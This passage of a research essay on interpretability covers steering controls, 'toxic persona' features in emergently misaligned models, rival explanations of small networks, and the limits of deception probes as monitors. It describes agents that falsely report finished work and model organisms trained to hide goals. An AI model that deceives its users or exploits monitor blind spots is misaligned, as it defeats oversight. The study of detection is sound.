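| Patch along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same, without the causally disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Patch the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, all three edits worked. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random matrices, so a search can find a direction that changes the output even in a layer with no learned weights.

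Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Some of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They show that the test also rejects the correct answer, the third unit of the toy network, which everyone would agree carries the input. Patching that unit changes the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 after they remove the part of its direction that cannot affect the output.

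They also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to count as a discovery. The edit to the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. A large proportional fall in preference can leave the answer unchanged, for instance when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three edits of this size could together change the answer.

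Wu and colleagues are right about the toy network, and Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that its division into disconnected, dormant and working units is artificial. The disagreement matters less for GPT-2, because Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also concluded that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Both papers support two checks that take little work, which are patching the whole component as well as the chosen direction and counting how often the answer changes. The invented team should be especially careful if it chose its signature by searching for a direction that changes how often the model lies.

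### Controls for a steering experiment

Suppose the team adds its direction during honest conversations and the model starts to give false answers. This could happen for several reasons unrelated to deception, and each needs its own control.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal norm (length) | Any push of this size does the same |
| Directions for other concepts | Many meaningful directions do the same |
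| A dose curve, with several strengths and both signs | The effect depends on one extreme setting |
| Unrelated tasks | The edit harms the model's abilities in general |
| Text quality | The output is garbled and the grader misjudges it |

Steering a model in a random direction can have a considerable effect. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models towards admitting ignorance on trivia questions. Among questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the share they now declined to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

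Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They did not match their random directions by norm because two interventions of equal norm can disturb a model to very different degrees. Their control is stricter than matching by norm if the random direction has little effect on the model. It covers only neutral text, so the team would need to test unrelated tasks separately.

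Quirke's arithmetic heads in Qwen show the value of also testing unrelated tasks. Measured by log-probability, removing the heads hurt arithmetic much more than any other task tested. But the share of questions on which the model's answer changed from right to wrong was 9.2% for arithmetic and 10.0% for the worst-affected control, so by this measure the heads were not specific to arithmetic.

An effect that grows steadily with steering strength can also be misleading. Quirke steered Qwen along a direction that seemed to carry choices such as "largest" or "smallest". The intended answer's log-probability rose by 0.067, 0.127 and 0.222 at one, two and four times the initial strength. But even the strongest steering changed no answers on ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided, and log-probabilities could move about as much in same-answer controls.

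Steering with directions for other concepts is the control most likely to reveal a wrong label. For the deception signature, good candidates are sarcasm, disobedience and the voice of a film villain. If adding a sarcasm direction produces just as many false answers, the steering result does not support the label "deception" over "sarcasm".

### The "toxic persona" feature

One of the best-supported labels for an unwanted trait comes from OpenAI. Researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on insecure code makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features.

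"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compares the activity of GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice in several fields, and selects 1,000 features whose activity increased. It then steers GPT-4o with each one and keeps the ten that most strongly produce misaligned answers. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role, so the paper names it "toxic persona". Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, which is evidence that it is sufficient for misalignment. Subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better, which is evidence that it is also necessary.

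The experiment had several of the controls a steering claim needs. Wang and colleagues varied the steering strength and limited incoherent answers to 10%. Models they fine-tuned on correct advice did not become misaligned, and the change in the feature's activity perfectly separated these models from the misaligned ones. They also compared the feature with others on a broader set of prompts and found different effects, which a generic disturbance would not produce. "Toxic persona" led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors.

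The main text reports no comparison with random directions of equal norm and no tests of whether steering harms unrelated abilities. Screening 1,000 features partly makes up for the missing comparison, since the ten that remained had stronger effects than the rest. But Wang and colleagues selected those ten by their steering effect on the same 44 prompts used for the main results, which tends to exaggerate the effect. A fresh set of prompts would give a fairer estimate.

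In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used random directions as a control. They took a persona direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another that shared only its initial training. This made 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, so the effect of adding a random direction could account for more than a third of the total. Ablating the persona direction in a misaligned model reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, which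 shows that the direction contributed to the misalignment but that about half remained without it.

They also steered models away from the direction while fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. This raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model, and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Steering with random directions caused no increase. A developer who read "toxic persona" as "the cause of misalignment" would have expected the rate to fall.

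OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that a feature it calls "assistant persona" was less active in misaligned models than in the comparison models. Strengthening this feature brought the misalignment score below 1%, a larger improvement than any other feature gave. The fact that subtracting "toxic persona" also suppresses misalignment therefore doesn't show that "toxic persona" is the only feature that controls the behaviour, or even the best one for controlling it.

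The evidence supports the claim that the "toxic persona" feature influences misaligned behaviour in the tested models. It gives weaker support to the claim that the feature explains emergent misalignment as a whole, because Wang and colleagues found that no single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour in any of their fine-tuned models.

### Good probes and good steering directions

The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best for changing it, though researchers often assume it is when they train a probe and then steer with the same direction. Suppose activations have two entries, and the averages for true and false statements differ by 1 in each. Within each group, the first entry has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. A probe should give the noisy first entry little weight, so the best direction for detection is (1/9, 1), which separates the groups by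 1.05 standard deviations. The difference of averages, (1, 1), separates them by only 0.63. But steering along (1/9, 1) far enough to remove the difference in the second entry would remove only a ninth of the difference in the first.

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

*w*(*λ*) ∝ (*Σ* + *λI*)⁻¹ Δ*μ*

Here Δ*μ* is the difference of averages, *Σ* describes how activations vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small *λ* corrects strongly for noisy entries, while a very large one gives the plain difference of averages. The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

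In all three models, the best probe for each concept differed from the best steering direction. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. But directions closer to the difference of averages worked better for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had 21% to 64% as much effect as steering with the difference of averages when their side effects were equal. For sentiment, the two were about equally strong. In the main experiment, an intermediate direction changed sentiment 27% to 56% more than the difference of averages did, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering.

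A probe that steers badly may still be a good detector. The hypothetical team's direction is a difference of averages, which is reasonable for steering but probably not the most accurate detector. If the team switches to a better probe for monitoring, it can't assume that its steering results apply to the new probe.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar split between attention heads. They gave four Llama and Qwen models examples of relations such as opposites, in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. They ranked the heads by causal effect on the answers and, separately, by how consistently each head represented the relation across formats. In every model, the two top-five lists had no heads in common, and the top-20 lists shared at most four.

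The researchers also built a steering vector from each list of heads and used it to push a model towards the opposite of "salty". When the vectors came from English examples, both strongly favoured "sweet". When they came from multiple-choice examples, the vector from the causal heads mainly made the model more likely to print an opening bracket, while the vector from the consistent heads still favoured "sweet". A researcher who had steered only with English examples could have named the causal vector "opposite" without noticing that it also carried the prompt's format.

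## Whether a different label would fit equally well

The labels "opposite" and "opposite, in this prompt format" fit a steering vector equally well when the only evidence is English examples. Statisticians would say that the label is not identifiable, because the available evidence leaves more than one possibility. Similarly, someone who knows only that *x* + *y* = 10 cannot identify *x* by measuring the sum more precisely. They need a second equation, such as *x* − *y* = 2.

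### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a network small enough to check by hand. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so it always equals the input.

Suppose one researcher says that unit A carries the input to the output, and another says that unit B does. Each is proposing a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly produces the behaviour by itself. The usual test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it. The output still equals the input when either unit is ablated alone, so both researchers' circuits pass. A circuit that contains both units passes too.

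Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 gives different results for the two rival circuits. The real network outputs 1, but the second researcher, who thinks A is irrelevant, has to predict 0.

| Explanation | Output after ablating the rest | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Equals the input | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | Equals the input | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Equals the input | 1 | 1 |
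| The real network | Equals the input | 1 | 1 |

Adding questions like these can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. But the researchers knew which units to set here because they could see the wiring. In a large network, a backup pathway may matter only for some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it.

### The argument for reporting ties

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* builds a general argument on such cases:

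1. An explanation is a simplified model that answers chosen questions about a network.
2. Several incompatible models often answer those questions equally well.
3. When that happens, the evidence gives no reason to prefer any one of them.
4. An interpretability method should therefore report the whole tied set.

The first premise is a definition. To apply it, a researcher chooses the questions, the kinds of explanation to allow and a way to score errors. The score of an explanation *e* is its average error:

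*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

Here *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one allowed *e* has the lowest *L*. The paper doesn't forbid researchers from choosing questions that favour a preferred label. It only calls for them to state their choices, so that readers can recognise them as assumptions.

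The second premise is an empirical claim, and the paper gives two reasons to expect ties. One is underspecification, where many models fit the same observations, as with the two possible names for Jayabahu's truth probe. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, like A and B. According to the paper, underspecification mainly affects probes and SAEs, and researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, where the main remedy is more targeted interventions.

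Nobody can fully follow the conclusion for a large language model, because there is no way to list every explanation that fits. The paper's practical advice is for researchers to check whether their result changes with the random seed, dataset or type of intervention, and to say which alternatives they have not ruled out.

### How many explanations fit a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the labels that fit equally well in networks small enough to search. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways, such as checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

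The researchers first ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each placement of values on neurons by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 placements with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

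The figure of 45,000 exaggerates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. The logic-gate readings only had to match the activations, and no intervention tested them. The 159 placements are stronger evidence of a real problem, because they passed the kind of swap test that settled the case of A and B.

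More explanations fit equally well as the networks grew. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

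Language models learn far more tasks than these networks, which might reduce the number of explanations that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

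### When any algorithm fits any network

Swap tests need a map that says which activations correspond to which step of the algorithm. Under a theory called causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm describes any network. The proof covers the kind of swap that researchers use in practice, and it needs five assumptions:

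- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with pieces of text.
- Every input produces different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute from them what the algorithm would do. If each output has some activation that produces it, the map can insert the one that produces the algorithm's answer. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

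Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice, using the Pythia language models and the kind of recipient-naming task that Makelov and colleagues had given GPT-2. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. With a small neural network as the map, the algorithm correctly predicted the effect of nearly every swap, even in models with random weights. The result for random weights goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

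Linear maps, which are simpler, gave more informative results. Their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. The complicated maps also failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that weren't in their training data. In another task, an algorithm that starts by copying the first input scored about 50% with every type of map, probably because even the most complicated map was too small.

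The theorem doesn't apply to the invented team's signature, because projecting an activation onto a direction is a linear operation. But the restriction to linear maps is an assumption about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored nonlinearly. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Until there is one, a team that uses a complicated map should at least repeat the analysis on random networks and test the map on new kinds of input.

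### A dispute about permutations

Two research groups have reached incompatible conclusions about the same kind of network. The network learned to combine permutations, which are ways to reorder a list. A list of five items has 120 permutations, and applying two in a row always has the same effect as applying a single permutation. The network was given the two permutations and had to output the single equivalent one.

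Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. In their account, it turns permutations *a* and *b* into matrices *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*) and gives each possible answer *c* the score

score(*c*) = tr[*ρ*(*a*) *ρ*(*b*) *ρ*(*c*⁻¹)]

Here *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest for the correct answer. Scores from two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers ablated the main matrix product in the hidden layer, the network's loss (a measure of its error) rose from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from random guessing. Ablating components considered noise under this account did not increase the loss.

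Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different algorithm. In their account, neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the orderings with item 5 in first place. A firing neuron indicates that the answer lies outside a particular set. With five items and five positions there are 25 such sets, and knowing which ones contain the answer is enough to identify it.

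The coset account from Stander and colleagues also had strong experimental support. Removing the neurons that didn't sort permutations into cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Each neuron sets negative values to zero, which discards useful information under the coset account. When they made the neurons use absolute values instead, the networks' loss fell, which wouldn't be expected under the matrix account. They found no sign of matrix multiplication apart from one simple case. They could also explain why the matrix scores had matched the outputs so well, because counting the cosets that two permutations share gives numbers that correlate with those scores.

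In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) agreed with what both earlier accounts said about individual neurons, but found that neither explained how the neurons work together. Both accounts had overlooked a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. A neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they have both of the properties that the earlier papers described.

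Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested the new account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee a minimum with less computation. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, and checking them took about a third as long as trying every pair. Proofs based on the coset account gave no useful guarantee for any of the networks. The group warns that this is weak evidence against the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves further choices. They also say they understand only about half of their networks.

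Other researchers repeated the interventions used to test the coset account on a network that the account could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the original results were only weak evidence for it.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens its case for auditing with this dispute and notes that both conflicting papers had passed peer review. The researchers on both sides had advantages that nobody studying deception in a language model has. Their networks had a single hidden layer, they could test every possible input, and mathematicians already understood the task thoroughly.

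### SAE features from another training run

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can change its features. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Leask and colleagues that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activations. They also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which individual features could differ between training runs while the subspaces they occupied stayed much the same.

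A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first entry of an activation stands for deception and the second for finance. One SAE might learn the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), which a researcher would name "deception" and "finance". Another might learn (1, 1) and (1, −1), or "financial deception" and "deception about other things". Both can reconstruct the activation (3, 1) exactly with two active features:

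(3, 1) = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

Neither the reconstruction nor the number of active features gives a reason to prefer one set of names. Which label fits can also depend on the size of the SAE, because a larger SAE has room for narrower features. A small SAE might represent all deception with one feature, while a larger one might divide deception by topic.

A researcher who reports a "deception" feature should train several SAEs with different seeds and sizes and say how often a similar feature appears. If it appears only once, a claim about the subspace may still hold, but the claim that "the model has a deception feature" would go beyond the evidence.

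### Is one algorithm really there?

A realist would say that a trained network runs a particular algorithm whether or not anyone can identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says its argument is compatible with this view, because a realist also needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. If several explanations fit the evidence equally well, that doesn't prove that no true explanation exists. For example, the network with units A and B has two working pathways, even though an explanation with only one of them passed the ablation test.

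The permutation dispute gives realists some encouragement, since closer study found structure that both earlier groups had missed. The XOR network is a harder case for them. Causal abstraction is supposed to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, but two different algorithms passed its usual test perfectly in this network. A realist can answer that the test is too lenient, but then has to propose a stricter one. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to leave out a component only for a causal reason. The explanation "A alone" would fail because there is no causal reason to leave out B.

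### Choosing the simplest explanation

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, develop criteria of this kind for interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts simplicity as a legitimate way to narrow the choice, but notes that it doesn't always leave a single winner. "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple. Worse, a researcher who preferred smaller circuits would reject "A and B", the only explanation that survives the further interventions.

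Simplicity didn't determine which explanation was right in the XOR case either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

It is also hard to know what counts as simple for a network. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn smaller matrices, but the networks often learned larger ones. The networks also learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later found that a complete circuit for the more common set needs at least 25 neurons and one for the other needs at least 100, which probably explains the difference. Researchers could measure simplicity in neurons only after they had worked out how the circuit used them, so this measure could not have guided them to the explanation.

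### When a tie is harmless

Researchers don't always need to choose between two labels that fit equally well. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues use this example when they ask whether interpretability needs unique explanations. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network.

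That is a reasonable standard, but whether a tie is harmless depends on what the explanation is for. Either one-unit explanation is enough to predict the output of the network with units A and B. Someone who believes the "A alone" explanation and wants to stop the network from ever outputting 1 will ablate A and find that nothing has changed.

If the invented team only wants to find more conversations in which the model was told to lie and did so, it can call its signature either "deception" or "obeying an order to mislead". To monitor the sales agent, which lies without being told to, the team has to find out which name is right. Until then, it can report that its score separates ordered lies from honest answers and that both names are still possible.

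## How well a label works as a diagnostic test

Suppose the invented team shows that its direction does respond to deception. It starts using the direction to score the furniture shop's sales agent, and one conversation passes the threshold. As with a positive medical test, the probability that the agent lied depends on more than the quality of the test.

### From a flag to a probability

In medicine, a test's recall is called its sensitivity, and its precision, the share of flags that are right, is its positive predictive value. Its false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags. Bayes' rule connects them:

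*P*(deceptive | flag) = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false positive rate and *b* is the base rate, the share of all conversations that are deceptive. Suppose *s* is 0.57 and *f* is 0.02, and the team scores 100,000 conversations:

| | One in ten is deceptive | One in a thousand is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive conversations | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 5,700 | 57 |
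| False flags | 1,800 | 1,998 |
| Share of flags that are right | 76% | 3% |

The test has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both columns. In the second, honest conversations are so common that the 2% flagged by mistake far outnumber the 57 correct flags. At that base rate and sensitivity, most flags would be correct only if the false positive rate were below about 0.06%.

A flag that is right 3% of the time can still be useful. A random sample of 2,055 conversations would contain about two deceptive ones, whereas the 2,055 flagged ones contain 57, so the flagged ones are worth reading. But the team shouldn't conclude from a single flag that the agent lied.

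A low score is weaker evidence than a high one here. In the first column, 4,300 of the 92,500 unflagged conversations are deceptive, so not being flagged lowers the probability of deception only from 10% to about 5%. The 5% figure depends heavily on the sensitivity, which is usually harder to measure than the false positive rate because measuring it requires examples of real deception.

### Reverse inference in brain imaging

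In brain imaging, reverse inference means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. The neuroscientist Russ Poldrack criticised the practice in an influential 2006 paper. A later imaging study, *When fixing problems kills personal development*, recounts a classic example. Early work found that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex depends on how much cognitive conflict a task involves, and many papers then treated activity there as a sign of conflict. But mental or physical effort can activate the same region without conflict.

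*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* writes the inference out with Bayes' rule:

*P*(process | activity) = *P*(activity | process) × *P*(process) / *P*(activity)

An experiment that induces conflict and measures activity in a brain region estimates only *P*(activity | process). If the region is active in most tasks, *P*(activity) is large, and its activity is weak evidence for the process. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* notes that some brain structures are like this, so their activity does little to identify which function is involved. Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve conflict and 60% of tasks that don't, and 30% of all tasks involve conflict. Observing activity then raises the probability of conflict from 30% to only 36%.

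The team's experiments also show only that scores tend to be high when the model lies. Someone monitoring the model needs to know how often it is lying when the score is high, which depends on how often other things, such as sarcasm and fiction, produce high scores.

*When fixing problems kills personal development* also argues that rejecting every reverse inference is too pessimistic, and the arithmetic supports this. A positive result multiplies the odds by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 1.3 for the brain region and 28.5 for the deception test above.

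*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* adds that *P*(process) depends on the task. So a deception monitor's predictive value, measured in one setting, doesn't carry over to another where deception is rarer.

### What a high AUROC leaves open

The figures in the worked example come from a real probe. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 477 everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and other applications. Each task put the agent under some pressure, such as a conflicting order or a corrupted file. One agent had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and told the user it had sent the printable label.

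The researchers trained linear probes to detect such reports. On real transcripts from Gemini agents, the probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. Its sensitivity depended heavily on the threshold:

| False alarms per neutral turn | Runs with false claims that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

An AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a monitor has to use a single threshold that few honest transcripts exceed. Suppose every deceptive transcript scores higher than 97 out of 100 honest ones and lower than the other three. The AUROC is 0.97, but a threshold that flags at most two of the 100 honest transcripts misses every deceptive one.

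The 56.8% is also imprecise because it is 21 of 37 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 71%. Only two other runs in the test set involved concealment or evasive wording, so the results provide very little evidence about subtler deception.

A bigger problem is that the probe's sensitivity is measured per run, while its 2% false positive rate is per turn. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, about 28% of honest runs (1 − 0.98¹⁶) would contain at least one. With one run in ten deceptive, only 19% of flagged runs would be deceptive, compared with 76% in the earlier table. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would raise the 19%, but it would reach 76% only if they all fell in the same 2% of honest runs.

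Similar details have changed published results. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented a well-known 2025 deception probe in *Did you lie?*. The probe judged a whole answer by its average score, but the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. When they corrected this mismatch, the probe's sensitivity on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Base rates also varied widely between the agents in *AgentDecept*. Judges found deception in 24.8% of runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% by GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 by Claude Opus 5. Even if the probe had a false positive rate of 2% per run and worked equally well on all the agents, about 90% of its flags would be right for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. The tasks were designed to tempt the agents, so deception is probably rarer in ordinary use.

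Zhang and colleagues replayed the agents' transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than the agents' own. A monitor built this way may be useful, but its score describes how GLM-4.7-Flash represents another model's text, so it can't support a claim about what was happening inside Gemini.

### Where the true answers come from

To measure sensitivity, researchers need transcripts they already know are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need most. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Whether a statement fits that definition depends on the system's beliefs and goals, which may not be clear from what it says.

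They compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One could investigate by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers can usually assume that an animal has drives such as hunger and infer its beliefs from its behaviour, but they are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model. A chat may also include no actions to compare with the model's words.

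Researchers have four main sources of examples, and each has a different weakness.

**Instructed lies** are the easiest to collect, but a model that lies on request may be role-playing. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, in which a secret service agent has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini's answer described its posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. It often guessed "an AI safety researcher" when asked who would write prompts like those in MASK.

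A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. They think the prompt had changed its belief about its identity, which would make its claim to be Qwen a mistake rather than a lie.

Success on one kind of instructed lie is also weak evidence of success on others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested a probe trained on a standard pair of instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. Across ten datasets its average AUROC was 0.689, and on one it was 0.374, which is worse than chance. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. By contrast, probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

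The paper then introduces instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best type for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, but this score is inflated in the same way as the score of the best of the team's 180 signatures. In a fairer test on artificial data, the probe for a given type of deception beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in 8. This partly supports the paper's advice to choose a probe for a specific threat.

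**Judged transcripts** can capture lies that the agent wasn't instructed to tell, as in *AgentDecept*, where a language model compared each report with the record of the agent's actions. But a judge can only mark deception that appears in the record, and judges make mistakes. Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck a published set of answers to dangerous multiple-choice questions, in which wrong answers were supposed to be deliberate. The model disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels, apparently because the original answer key contained many errors.

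Even a low error rate in the ground truth matters when false alarms are rare. Suppose 1% of the transcripts marked "honest" are actually lies, and a probe flags all of them. If the probe's measured false positive rate is 2%, half of its apparent false alarms are correctly flagged lies.

Some judges also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Smith and colleagues accept the chain of thought as good evidence when the model writes that it intends to deceive. But this method labels deception as honest when the model doesn't write down its intent, so a detector could do well on such data by responding only to deception that the model spells out.

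**Elicited beliefs** come from asking a model the same question with and without pressure. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) kept only the multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then hinted at a different answer. If the model switched, they treated its new answer as contrary to its belief. This label can be wrong, because the hint may have persuaded the model that the new answer is correct.

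**Model organisms** are models that researchers have trained to have a known trait, such as a secret they deny having. They come closest to the danger that motivates this research, a model that acquires a hidden goal in training and conceals it. But researchers still have to show that the model believes what it denies, and has not only learned to produce the denial.

### Do model organisms really lie?

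Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the relevant beliefs. They then trained 13 of their own. One type learned to treat every user as a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form. The researchers kept a lie only if the model's chain of thought showed a belief that contradicted it. For some organisms, they also checked that the belief affected behaviour on new kinds of tasks.

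Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is somewhat circular. To prove that an organism is lying, they must first detect the lie by some other method, so the test excludes any lie that no method can yet detect.

They compared detectors on these organisms and on ordinary models prompted to lie about trivia. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of honest answers that a detector leaves unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

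| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe had almost no value as a yes-or-no test for trained liars, though its AUROC of 0.75 means its scores still carried some information. Its threshold was set on ordinary chat and was evidently wrong for this setting. A team monitoring a new model could make the same mistake without noticing, because it would have no known lies to check the threshold against.

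Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with seven of the same types of organism and one of their own. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which the text establishes whether a statement is false, then tested whether the probes could distinguish an organism's denial of its real goal from its denial of a goal it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, and just above 0.8 for the two that concealed a belief about the user's gender. Both teams selected lies that showed in the chain of thought, so neither result covers a model that lies without writing out its reasons.

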